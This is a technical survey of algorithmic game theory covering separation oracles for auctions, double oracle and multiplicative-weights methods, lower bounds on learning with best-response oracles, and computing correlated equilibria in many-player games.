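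### Auctions and feasible allocation probabilities

Auction designers faced the same difficulty. Suppose a seller has several items and knows the distribution of each bidder's type, which is the list of values the bidder places on the items. The seller wants the auction with the highest expected revenue among those in which bidders do best by reporting their types truthfully. An allocation rule must cover every combination of reports, and ten bidders with five possible types each can produce 9,765,625 combinations.

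Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2012), in *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, describe an auction by marginals instead. Let πⱼ(A) be the probability that a given bidder gets item j after reporting type A, and p(A) the expected price. With three items, the ten bidders need only 150 such probabilities. If a bidder's values for separate items add up, truthfulness requires

Σⱼ vⱼ(A)πⱼ(A) − p(A) ≥ Σⱼ vⱼ(A)πⱼ(B) − p(B)

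for every pair of types A and B. These constraints are linear, and so is the revenue.

The remaining problem is to decide which probabilities are possible. Suppose there is one item and two bidders, each of whom independently has a high or a low type with probability ½. No auction can give the item to every bidder with a high type, since both may have one. To prove this by a separating inequality, assign a value of 1 to each high type and 0 to each low type. Giving the item to every high type would yield an average value of ½ + ½ = 1. The best allocation yields 1 when at least one bidder has a high type, which happens with probability ¾. Every possible auction therefore satisfies ½π₁(high) + ½π₂(high) ≤ ¾, where the subscripts now refer to the bidders.

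Cai and colleagues show that the possible vectors always form a polytope, and that optimising over it means choosing, for each combination of types, the feasible allocation with the greatest total value. This is ordinary welfare maximisation with artificial values, so an algorithm for it does what a best-response oracle does in a game, and the 1981 construction turns it into a separation oracle. The resulting auction randomly picks one of a few rules, each of which transforms the bids into artificial values and then maximises their total. Cai and colleagues optimise for a random sample of type combinations instead of all of them, which adds a small error ε.

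### An oracle whose accepted points need not form a convex set

Welfare maximisation is often NP-hard, for example when the items are links in a network and each bidder wants a path. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2013), in *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization*, therefore replace the exact algorithm with an α-approximation. The artificial values can be negative, so the approximation factor must hold for negative weights too. If the seller may withhold any item, an algorithm for non-negative weights is enough, for the same reason as in security games where guards can skip a target.

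Let P be the polytope of possible vectors and A(w) the vector that the algorithm yields for weights w. Three regions inside P explain what survives:

- αP contains every vector of P multiplied by α.
- P₁ contains every π with πᵀw ≤ A(w)ᵀw for all weights w.
- P₂ is the convex hull of all the vectors A(w).

Each region contains the one above it. For any w, a vector in αP scores at most α times the maximum, and A(w) scores at least that much, so the vector is in P₁. If a vector is outside P₂, some w gives it a higher score than every point of P₂, including A(w), so it is not in P₁ either.

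To test π, the new oracle runs an inner ellipsoid search for weights w with πᵀw > A(w)ᵀw. If it finds such weights, it returns the corresponding inequality as a cut, and otherwise it accepts π. Cai and colleagues call this a "weird separation oracle" because the accepted points need not form a convex set or even a connected one. Suppose P is the interval [0, 1], and A returns 1 for some positive weights and ½ for others. The search may reject 0.8 because it tries a weight for which A returns ½, but accept 0.9 because it tries different weights there and A returns 1 for all the positive ones.

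The auction still earns at least α(OPT − ε), where OPT is the best possible revenue. Multiplying all allocation probabilities and prices by α preserves truthfulness and multiplies revenue by α, so αP contains an auction with at least α times the best revenue over P. Every cut is valid for P₁ and therefore for αP, so when the revenue target is at most that amount, no cut removes the truthful auctions in αP that meet it. The method must therefore accept a point, because otherwise the ellipsoid would shrink until it was too small to contain those auctions.

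The accepted vector also corresponds to a real auction. If it lay outside the convex hull of the vectors A(w) that the inner search collected, some weights would separate it from all of them, and the inner search runs long enough to find those weights. The vector is therefore a mixture of the collected vectors, and a small linear programme finds the proportions. In 2003 Klaus Jansen had shown how to turn an approximation algorithm into an oracle that either confirms that a point lies in P or separates it from αP, but his result did not provide this mixture.

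The guarantee depends on the seller's right to keep the items, which puts the zero vector in P. In the two-item choice above, ½P is the segment from (½, 0) to (0, ½), which contains no mixed strategy.

The same construction can recover strategies under additive error, where Ahmadinejad and colleagues obtained only payoffs. Suppose the strategy polytope contains a ball of radius r, and shift the polytope so that the ball's centre is at the origin. For any weight vector of length 1, the maximum is then at least r, so a value within ε of the maximum is at least 1 − ε/r times the maximum. The weird oracle accepts only mixtures of strategies that the approximate algorithm returned, so the player can play any point it accepts. If the polytope is not full-dimensional, the ball has to lie within the subspace that contains the polytope.

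### Payoffs with diminishing returns

In the network interdiction games of the previous section, knowing the probability of a checkpoint on each edge is not enough to work out how often the defender stops the attacker. Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, still computes with these probabilities and bounds the resulting loss. The method applies when the defender's payoff is submodular, which means that an extra checkpoint helps less when more are already in place.

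Wilder treats a vector x of edge probabilities as if each checkpoint were placed independently. A defender who guards exactly one edge of a k-edge path, chosen uniformly at random, always stops an attacker who takes that path. Independent checkpoints with probability 1/k on each edge stop the attacker with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is ¾ for k = 2 and approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as k grows. For submodular payoffs the ratio is never worse than 1 − 1/e, so restricting the search to independent placements keeps at least that fraction of the optimal value.

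Finding the best independent placement loses a second factor of 1 − 1/e. For each x, the defender's payoff is the minimum over all the attacker's paths, and this minimum is concave only in directions where no probability falls. The algorithm starts near zero and takes K small steps, each towards the set of edges that most improves the payoff. Each step closes at least about 1/K of the gap to the optimum, so at most about (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, or 1/e, of the gap remains after K steps. The combined guarantee is (1 − 1/e)², or about 0.40, of the optimum, minus a small additive error.

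Independent draws could place more checkpoints than the defender has. Wilder therefore converts x into legal sets of checkpoints with a rounding method that never lowers the expected value of a submodular function.

The attacker's oracle only has to find a best response to placements that cover each edge e independently with probability xₑ. The chance of passing along a path unseen is then the product of 1 − xₑ over its edges, so taking logarithms turns the search for the safest path into a shortest-path problem with edge lengths −log(1 − xₑ). Finding the attacker's best path against an arbitrary mixed strategy is NP-hard. If a game has an oracle that can find best responses to mixtures of many independent placements, Wilder's guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, because such mixtures can approximate any mixed strategy.

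### Finding an under-paid coalition

Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, use separation to divide credit among the people whose work a large language model draws on for an answer. Each set S of creators has a value v(S) between 0 and 1, which estimates how good the answer would have been with their work alone. All the creators together have a value of 1. The least core consists of the shares u that solve

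minimise ε subject to Σ uᵢ = 1, u ≥ 0, and the sum of uᵢ over S ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S.

Suppose there are three creators and any two of them suffice for a full answer. Equal shares give each pair 2/3, which is 1/3 short. No division makes the largest shortfall smaller, because the three pairs' shares always total 2 and would need to total 3 for no pair to be short. If the shares are (½, ½, 0) and ε is 1/3, the coalition of the first and third creators violates its constraint, because it gets ½ and needs at least 2/3.

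This programme is a zero-sum game in which the first player picks a creator i and the second picks a coalition S. The second player's payoff is v(S), minus 1 if i belongs to S. The shares are the first player's mixed strategy, and the second player's best response is the most underpaid coalition. The first player has few strategies, as in the search games, but payoffs can be negative, so the multiplicative guarantee of Hellerstein and colleagues does not apply.

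Harris and colleagues first use an oracle that samples m coalitions and reports any under-paid one it finds. Each cut is a valid constraint, so the ellipsoid method never cuts off the least core. If more than a fraction δ of coalitions were under-paid, the oracle would miss all of them with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is about 0.00004 for δ = 0.01 and m = 1,000. With high probability, the final shares therefore leave at most a fraction δ of coalitions with a shortfall greater than the least-core optimum.

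The guarantee does not cover rare coalitions. Suppose 32 creators are split into two halves, and a coalition has a value of 1 if it contains either half and 0 otherwise. The two halves must share a total of 1, so the true minimum of ε is ½. About one coalition in 33,000 has a value of 1, and a thousand uniform draws miss all of these about 97 per cent of the time, in which case the oracle would accept ε = 0.

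In experiments, Harris and colleagues replace the ellipsoid method with constraint generation, which repeatedly solves the programme with the constraints found so far. They also test an oracle in which a language model proposes coalitions that may be under-paid. When this oracle finds none, some may still exist, so the reported ε may be too low. They therefore test each division on 4,096 separately sampled coalitions and record the 99th percentile of the shortfall.

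On a set of web-search questions with 32 documents each, constraint generation with random sampling reached a shortfall of about 0.64 after a median of roughly 2,200 model calls. An earlier method that samples all its coalitions in advance needed 8,192 calls to match that. On a second, synthetic set of questions, the two methods reached 0.47 and 0.48. Versions with the language-model oracle stopped after a median of 64 to 145 calls, with shortfalls between 0.51 and 0.80 across the two sets. They also concentrated credit on a few documents, and in some versions up to 47 per cent of the documents that could answer a question alone received no credit.

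## Best-response methods without a small bilinear form, 2003 to 2023

The algorithms so far need either a short vector that determines a player's payoffs, at least approximately, or one player with few enough strategies to list. Some games have neither, including the following two, in which each player writes down a string of k bits. In the guessing game, the second player gets 1 from the first if the strings match and nothing otherwise. In the bigger-number game, the players read their strings as numbers, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Writing the payoff as xᵀMy takes vectors with at least as many coordinates as the rank of the payoff matrix, and in both games the rank grows in proportion to the number of strategies, 2ᵏ. With 20 bits, either game needs more than 250,000 coordinates.

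Best responses are still easy to compute. If the opponent's mixed strategy is a list of strings with probabilities, the guesser's best response is to name the most likely string, and the other player's is to write a string that is not on the list. In the bigger-number game, a player need only try the listed numbers and their neighbours.

### Column generation and the double oracle

Column generation, which practitioners use in place of the ellipsoid method, works when only one player has too many strategies to list. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) uses it to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. A shortest-path oracle supplies a new path in each round.

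The method still needs a written list of sensor placements. With two sensors and 100 possible locations there are 4,950 of them, and storing the costs of each takes too much memory. McMahan and his co-authors therefore proposed the double-oracle algorithm, which keeps a short list for each player:

1. Solve the small game in which both players use only their listed strategies.
2. Find each player's best response, among all strategies, to the opponent's mixture from step 1.
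3. Add the two responses to the lists and repeat. If neither is new, stop.

When the algorithm stops, each player's best response is already in the small game. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Until then, the two best responses give a lower and an upper bound on the full game's value.

The earlier security game, with one guard and three targets worth 3, 2 and 1, is a 3-by-3 game. Suppose both lists start with the first target:

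| Round | Guard's list | Attacker's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Guard's best response | Attacker's best response | Bounds on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | guard 1, attack 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | guard 1, attack 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | guard (0.6, 0.4), attack (0.4, 0.6) | nothing new | nothing new | 1.2 to 1.2 |

The third target never enters either list. If both lists start with the third target instead, the algorithm takes five rounds and ends up listing every strategy.

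The robot's game does have a compact linear programme, because the expected cost depends only on how often the robot makes each move from each place, but the double oracle was faster. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 sensor placements, a commercial solver took 8,713 seconds on the full programme, partly because it ran short of memory. The double oracle took 18 seconds and 30 rounds.

Every round except the last adds a strategy, so the algorithm always finishes, but this bounds the number of rounds only by the total number of strategies. In the guessing game, the first player repeatedly adds a new string, and the guesser adds the same string in the next round. After about 2t rounds each list holds t strings, and the first player could gain only 1/t by playing a string outside the list. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 200 rounds however long the strings are, although an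 exact equilibrium needs all 2ᵏ strings.

The bigger-number game comes from *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024). Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number. If M is the highest number listed so far, M + 1 beats every listed number and wins 2 against M, while any larger number wins only 1 each time. The best response is therefore never above M + 1, so the highest listed number rises by at most one per round. With 20-bit numbers, both starting numbers fall in the lower half with probability ¼, and double oracle then takes at least half a million rounds. Until the end, each player could win at least 1 against the other's mixture, although the value of the game is 0. The game can be described with only about k states, where k is the number of bits.

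Practitioners rarely see this. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds usually suffice for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. For StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, researchers used policy-space response oracles, which are versions that find approximate best responses by reinforcement learning. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) includes a proof that one such method reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds if the responses are exact, but it gives no bound on the number of rounds for general games.

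### Fictitious play

George Brown's fictitious play, from 1951, works without the small game. In each round, each player best responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum game.

In rock, paper, scissors, both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After 900 rounds, each has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, so an opponent who always played rock would win an average of 20/900, or about 0.022, per round. After 90,000 rounds, that average falls to 0.0022. This error shrinks like t^(−1/2) in the number of rounds t, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it does so in every game.

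The conjecture is false. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a 10-by-10 game in which the error falls only like t^(−1/3), with no ties between best responses after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed, for every k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player and an error of order t^(−1/k). For k = 8, each player has 76 strategies, and halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds.

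### Multiplicative weights

Fictitious play always chooses the strategy with the highest total payoff so far. The multiplicative weights method spreads probability over all the strategies, which gives it a much better guarantee. A player with N strategies starts by giving each a weight of 1, and in each round picks a strategy with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the player multiplies the weight of each strategy s by e^(ηu(s)), where u(s) is the payoff that s would have earned in that round and η is a small learning rate.

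The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned over T rounds, B, and what the player actually expected to earn, E. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. In each round the total weight grows by a factor of at most e^(ηv + η²/2), where v is the player's expected payoff in that round. After T rounds the total is therefore at most N · e^(ηE + η²T/2). It is also at least e^(ηB), the weight of the best strategy alone. Taking logarithms gives

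B − E ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

With η = √(2 ln N / T), the right-hand side is √(2T ln N). This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 how this leads to an equilibrium. Let both players use the method and average each player's mixed strategies over all rounds. Against the column player's average, no row earns more than (E + R)/T, where R is the bound on regret. Against the row player's average, no column holds the row player below (E − R)/T. The gap between these two numbers is at most 2R/T, and it bounds the sum of what the players could gain by deviating. As Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, put it, the exploitability is at most the average of the regrets per round, added over the two players. An error of ε therefore takes

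T = 8 ln N / ε²

rounds. For Blotto with 20 troops and 10 battlefields, ln N is about 16, so an error of 0.01 takes about 1.3 million rounds (with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1). Each round updates ten million weights.

If only one player has few enough strategies to list, the other can best respond to the current mixture in each round and has no regret at all. Then 2 ln N / ε² rounds are enough, with one oracle call in each. In the guard's game with η = 0.5, the attacker starts with probability ⅓ on each target, and the guard goes to the first. The attacker's probabilities become (0.19, 0.51, 0.31), and the guard moves to the second target. They then become (0.45, 0.27, 0.27), and the guard moves back to the first.

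Neither version works when both lists are exponentially long, because there are too many weights to store. In 2005, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a method that avoids storing them when payoffs are linear in a short vector. The player adds random noise to the running total of payoffs for each coordinate and calls the best-response routine on the noisy totals. Without that linearity, a player can run multiplicative weights on the strategies that a double oracle has found so far. Le Cong Dinh and colleagues analysed this approach in 2022 and obtained an error of order √(k ln k / T), where k is the length of the longer final list.

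Their method resets all weights whenever a strategy joins the list. Wang and colleagues give the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the list from the start. This takes one payoff evaluation, because a strategy's total payoff over τ rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy over those rounds. This initialisation removes the logarithm, provided that new strategies are not given too large a share of the play when they are added. The resulting bound covers only deviations to discovered strategies, and neither bound guarantees that k is small.

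### The price of another decimal place

| Method | What it needs besides best responses | Work for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method | payoff xᵀMy in n coordinates | polynomial in n and log(1/ε) |
| Multiplicative weights | a written list of N strategies | about (ln N)/ε² rounds, each updating N weights |
| Noisy totals | payoffs linear in n coordinates | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| Fictitious play | nothing | in some games, more than any fixed power of 1/ε |
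| Double oracle | nothing | up to the number of pure strategies |

Multiplicative weights needs a hundred times as many rounds to reduce the error tenfold. The same improvement takes the ellipsoid method a fixed number of extra steps, about 206,000 for the 211 variables of the Blotto programme, though each step may include an inner run. At an error of 0.01 a learning method is usually the better choice, but it can't get close enough in polynomial time to round its answer to an exact equilibrium.

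According to *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (2024), deterministic methods that multiply the payoff matrix by vectors from only one side need at least about ε^(−2) multiplications. Multiplying from both sides lowers this to about ε^(−2/3), which is still a power of 1/ε.

### A square-root barrier

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, showed that every algorithm that can only look up single payoffs and ask for best responses is slow on some games, as the double oracle is on the bigger-number game. They count one unit of time for each call and at least one for each strategy named in its input. No such algorithm, even a randomised one, can approximate the value of every N-by-N game with payoffs between 0 and 1 to within ¼, with probability above ⅔, in less time than a constant times √N/log³N.

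In the hard game, each player picks one of the N = 2ᵈ corners of a d-dimensional cube, written as strings of d bits. Two corners are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Every corner has a whole-number height, and every corner except the highest has a higher neighbour. The column player wins 1 if that player's corner is the higher one and 0 otherwise, except when both players pick the highest corner. The column player then wins ¼ if its height is even and ¾ if it is odd. Both players choosing the highest corner is an equilibrium, so the value of the game is ¼ or ¾, and anyone who can estimate it to within less than ¼ can tell whether the greatest height is even or odd.

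Now consider a best response to some list of corners. If the top is on the list, the best response is the top. If not, every listed corner has a higher neighbour, so the highest of all the neighbours lies above the whole list and wins outright. An oracle can therefore answer correctly by looking one step uphill, and it reveals no more than the algorithm could have found by checking the neighbours itself. Here is a cube with d = 3:

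| Corner | 010 | 100 | 101 | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

From 000 the best responses lead to 001, 011, 111 and finally 110, one bit at a time. The greatest height is 8, so the value is ¼.

In larger cubes the path can be very long. David Aldous proved in 1983 that some such landscapes are hard to search, and Scott Aaronson improved the lower bound in 2006 to about 2^(d/2)/d² height lookups. Each strategy an algorithm queries reveals at most d + 1 heights, which gives Hazan and Koren's bound.

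Starting from a randomly chosen corner can help, however. In the small cube, even the lowest corner, 010, is next to the highest. In general, the highest of √N random corners probably has only about √N corners above it, so climbing from there takes at most about √N steps. Hazan and Koren used this idea in an algorithm for arbitrary games. A strategy is a leader if it is at some point the best response to the opponent's average play so far, and leaders are ranked by when they last led. A random sample of slightly more than √N strategies very probably contains one of the last √N leaders, if there are that many. Multiplicative weights on the sample do about as well as that strategy until it last leads. After that, few leaders remain, and a second version of multiplicative weights tracks them from the oracle's answers.

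When both players use this algorithm, they reach error ε in about √N/ε² time, up to logarithmic factors. Without best-response oracles, the time must grow in proportion to N. For strings of 100 bits, the oracles reduce this factor from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁵, which is still far too large to be practical.

The polynomial algorithms for Blotto and the matching duel do not contradict this, because the hard game can't have a small bilinear form. Each best response climbs at least one level, so if the cube had only h different heights, an algorithm could start anywhere and reach the top in fewer than h calls. A hard landscape must therefore have at least √N heights, up to logarithmic factors. If we pick one corner of each height and sort them by height, their payoff matrix has ones above the diagonal and zeros below it. Its rank is therefore at least h − 1, and so is the dimension of any bilinear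 form. Running the ellipsoid method in that many dimensions would be no faster than the climb. The routines for polynomially separable games also accept any table of weights, while Hazan and Koren's oracle accepts only those that an opponent's mixed strategy produces.

### Dimensions that replace bilinearity

Learning theorists call the same kind of subroutine an empirical risk minimisation oracle. Given labelled examples, it returns the function in a class with the smallest total error. A learner with this oracle needs only about log N examples to learn a class of N functions if the examples are independent. Hazan and Koren's argument shows that learning with the oracle takes about √N time if an adversary picks the examples.

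In *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) studied the cases between these extremes. Their adversary can choose a new distribution in every round, but can't make any outcome more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. With σ = 1 the examples are independent, and as σ goes to 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted. A class of yes-or-no functions may be infinite if its VC dimension d is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which the class produces every possible pattern of answers.

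One of their algorithms commits to a function from the class in each round, makes a single oracle call per round, and reaches an average regret of ε after about d/(σε²) rounds. Any algorithm that commits in this way needs at least about σ^(−1/2) time, although about d log(1/σ)/ε² rounds are enough with unlimited computation. If the reference distribution is uniform over N points and σ = 1/N, the adversary can pick any point with certainty, and the lower bound is again √N.

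*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) returned to games and allowed both players infinitely many strategies. Some infinite games have no equilibrium. For example, if the players name whole numbers and the larger one wins, either player can beat any distribution the other commits to almost always by naming a large enough number. The cause is a ladder of strategies a₁, a₂, … for one player and b₁, b₂, … for the other, where the payoff is 1 if i ≤ j and 0 if i > j. The length of the longest ladder is called the threshold dimension. It is infinite in this game but at most 2 in the guessing game, even with infinitely many strings. Both games have payoff matrices of infinite rank, so rank alone does not distinguish them.

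Their algorithm is a double oracle in which the players take turns. The first player finds a nearly optimal mixture against the second player's finite list, using multiplicative weights for the second player and best responses for the first. The first player then adds all the pure strategies in that mixture to their own list. The second player does the same with the roles reversed, and the algorithm stops when a turn changes the value of the small game by no more than ε.

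Each new mixture of the first player keeps the payoff low against everything the second player had listed before, and each new mixture of the second player keeps it high against everything the first player has listed so far. A long run would therefore produce a long sequence of mixed strategies with a gap of about ε between high and low payoffs. Assos and colleagues prove that the length of such sequences is bounded if the game has finite Littlestone dimension, so the method stops. This dimension is the depth of the deepest tree of yes-or-no questions in which each possible sequence of answers matches some strategy. For payoffs between 0 and 1, they use a version of the dimension that ignores differences smaller than ε.

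If payoffs are 0 or 1 and the Littlestone dimension is L, the number of rounds is at most C^(L/ε²) for some constant C. A finite game with N strategies per player has L ≤ log₂ N, so the bound becomes N^O(1/ε²), which is far worse than Hazan and Koren's √N/ε². The bound is useful for infinite games, where Hazan and Koren's does not apply. The exponential dependence on L is unavoidable in general, since in the hidden-mountain game √N is at least 2^(L/2).

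## Correlated equilibria in many-player games, 2008 to 2015

The methods so far find equilibria of two-player games that are zero-sum or reduce to zero-sum ones. Outside that class, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium, a more permissive concept in which players can coordinate through a random signal. Linear inequalities define it in every game, but with many players the resulting linear programme has exponentially many variables. A separation oracle again makes the programme solvable, although this oracle does not compute a best response.

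### A traffic light

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, illustrate the idea with the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards a crossing, and each can stop or go. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff:

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Go | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver stops with probability ½, so they crash a quarter of the time and each gets 2.5 on average.

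A traffic light does better than the third equilibrium. A fair coin toss decides which driver sees red and which sees green. A driver who sees red knows the other will go, so stopping yields 1 and going yields 0. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so going yields 5 and stopping yields 4. Neither gains by disobeying the light, and each gets 3 on average.

In general, a profile s is a list with one action (pure strategy) for each player. A mediator draws a profile from a distribution x that all the players know, and tells each player privately only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by replacing a recommended action i with another action j while the others obey. For every player p and every pair of actions i and j, this requires

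Σ x(i, t) · [u_p(i, t) − u_p(j, t)] ≥ 0,

where u_p is the player's payoff and the sum runs over all combinations t of the other players' actions.

Chicken has four such constraints, which together require that (Stop, Go) and (Go, Stop) are each at least as likely as (Stop, Stop) and as (Go, Go). The distribution with the highest total payoff gives probability ⅓ to every profile except (Go, Go), and each driver's expected payoff is 10/3. When a driver is told to stop, the other is equally likely to stop or go, so stopping and going both have an expected payoff of 2.5.

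A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent. Independence is not a linear condition, so no linear programme of this kind describes the Nash equilibria.

### Few constraints, many variables

With n players and m actions each, the programme has mⁿ variables, one for each profile, but only nm(m − 1) incentive constraints. For 30 players with two actions each, that is about 1.07 billion variables and 60 constraints.

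If the input is a full table of payoffs, the table is as long as the linear programme, so an ordinary solver takes polynomial time. But most large games have much shorter descriptions. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them and adds up the payoffs. A game with 30 players and two actions each can be described by 435 small tables with 3,480 numbers in total. In a graphical game, the players are the nodes of a network, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it.

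The dual programme has few variables and many constraints, so it suits the ellipsoid method. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden start from the programme that maximises Σ x(s) subject to the incentive constraints and x ≥ 0, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Any nonzero solution can be multiplied by any positive number, so the maximum is either zero or infinite, and it is infinite exactly when a correlated equilibrium exists. The dual asks for non-negative weights y_p(i, j), one for each player and pair of actions, such that every profile s satisfies

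Σ_p Σ_j y_p(s_p, j) · [u_p(j, s₋p) − u_p(s)] ≥ 1,

where s_p is player p's action in s and s₋p stands for everyone else's. The term in brackets is what player p would gain by switching to j, so the left side is a weighted sum of gains from deviating. By duality, the dual is infeasible exactly when a correlated equilibrium exists. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the dual never has a solution.

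Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the ellipsoid method on the dual linear program even though it has no feasible point, an approach they call "ellipsoid against hope". The cuts collected during the run contain enough information to build a correlated equilibrium.

### A violated constraint from a Markov chain

The obvious oracle finds the most violated constraint, which belongs to the profile with the smallest weighted gain. Finding this profile, the mediator's best response to the weights y, can be NP-hard. One example is a polymatrix game with non-negative payoffs in which every player also has an extra action that makes both players' payoffs 0 in each of that player's two-player games. If every switch to the extra action has weight 1 and all other switches have weight 0, the weighted gain at a profile is minus the total payoff. The smallest gain then belongs to the profile with the largest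 total payoff, which is NP-hard to find in polymatrix games.

The ellipsoid method can use any valid inequality that fails at y, not just the most violated one. An average of the dual's constraints is a valid inequality, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden choose the average using an idea from a 1989 existence proof by Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler.

We can treat y_p(i, j) as the rate at which player p switches from action i to action j. After scaling, these rates define a Markov chain, a random process that moves between actions with probabilities that depend only on the current action. Every such chain has a stationary distribution, under which the chance of leaving each action equals the chance of arriving at it. Each player independently draws an action from the stationary distribution of their own chain.

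The average weighted gain is then zero. Because the draws are independent, p's action has its stationary distribution for any fixed actions of the other players. Switching according to the chain does not change this distribution, so it does not change p's average payoff. The same holds for every player, so averaging the dual's constraints at the point y gives 0 ≥ 1.

In the game of chicken, suppose the row driver switches from Stop to Go at rate 1 and back at rate 3, and the column driver switches at rate 2 in both directions. In their stationary distributions, the row driver stops with probability ¾ and the column driver with probability ½.

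| Profile | Probability | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, Stop | 3/8 | 3 |
| Stop, Go | 3/8 | −3 |
| Go, Stop | 1/8 | −5 |
| Go, Go | 1/8 | 5 |

The average is 0. Written as an inequality in the weights, the averaged constraint requires the column driver's rate from Stop to Go to exceed the rate from Go to Stop by at least 4. The two rates are equal at y, so the inequality cuts off y.

The algorithm then has three steps:

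1. Run the ellipsoid method on the dual. At each centre, compute the stationary distributions and use the averaged constraint as the cut.
2. Stop after polynomially many cuts, when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution.
3. If the cuts contradict one another, Farkas's lemma supplies non-negative multipliers that prove it. Scale the multipliers to add up to 1 and mix the product distributions behind the cuts in those proportions.

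The mixture satisfies every incentive constraint, so it is a correlated equilibrium. The algorithm finds the multipliers by solving a linear programme with one variable for each cut and one constraint for each player and pair of actions. To use the equilibrium, the mediator draws one of the product distributions and then draws each player's action from it independently.

### Computing expected payoffs

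A cut is an average over mⁿ profiles, so the algorithm needs a way to compute it without enumerating them. The coefficient of y_p(i, j) is the probability that p plays i, multiplied by p's expected gain from playing j instead of i when the others play independently. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden therefore require the polynomial expectation property, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute any player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently.

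Most familiar games have this property. In a graphical game, the algorithm adds up payoffs over the neighbours' actions only. In a polymatrix game, the expected payoff is the sum of the expected payoffs from the two-player games. In a congestion game, a dynamic programme adds the players one at a time and tracks how many use each resource. Suppose three other drivers independently take a road with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. After the first two, the chances of 0, 1 or 2 users are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. After the third, the chances of 0, 1, 2 or 3 users are 0.2, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.05. If the delay is 1, 2, 4 or 8 minutes for one, two, three or four cars, a driver who joins expects a delay of 2.7 minutes.

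If a polymatrix player gets the largest of the payoffs instead of their sum, the expected payoff is no longer a sum over pairs of players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left the complexity of such games open. If an arbitrary circuit computes the payoffs, finding the expected payoff is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

### A game with an irrational symmetric solution

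The 2008 paper presented the algorithm as exact. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, found a three-player game for which the algorithm can never produce an exact equilibrium.

Each player in their game chooses between two actions, here "in" and "out". If at most one of the other two players is in, being in gives a payoff 1 higher than being out. If both are in, it gives a payoff 2 lower. The game is symmetric, meaning the players are interchangeable. It has easy equilibria in which two players are in and one is out, and the mediator can choose at random which player is out.

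The algorithm cannot reach them. It starts from a ball, which treats all the players alike, so the first centre gives every player the same weights. Equal weights lead to equal stationary distributions and to a cut that also treats the players alike, and the same happens at every later step. The algorithm can therefore return only a mixture of distributions in each of which all three players are in with the same probability p, independently of one another.

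If both others are in with probability p, being in pays 1 − 3p² more than being out on average. For a mixture over different values of p, the two incentive constraints are

average of p(1 − 3p²) ≥ 0 and average of (1 − p)(1 − 3p²) ≤ 0.

Let q = 1/√3, about 0.577. Multiplying the first constraint by 1 − q and subtracting q times the second gives

average of (p − q)(1 − 3p²) ≥ 0.

But (p − q)(1 − 3p²) is negative for every p except q, so every distribution in the mixture must have p = q. Since q is irrational, and the algorithm works with rational numbers, it cannot represent q exactly.

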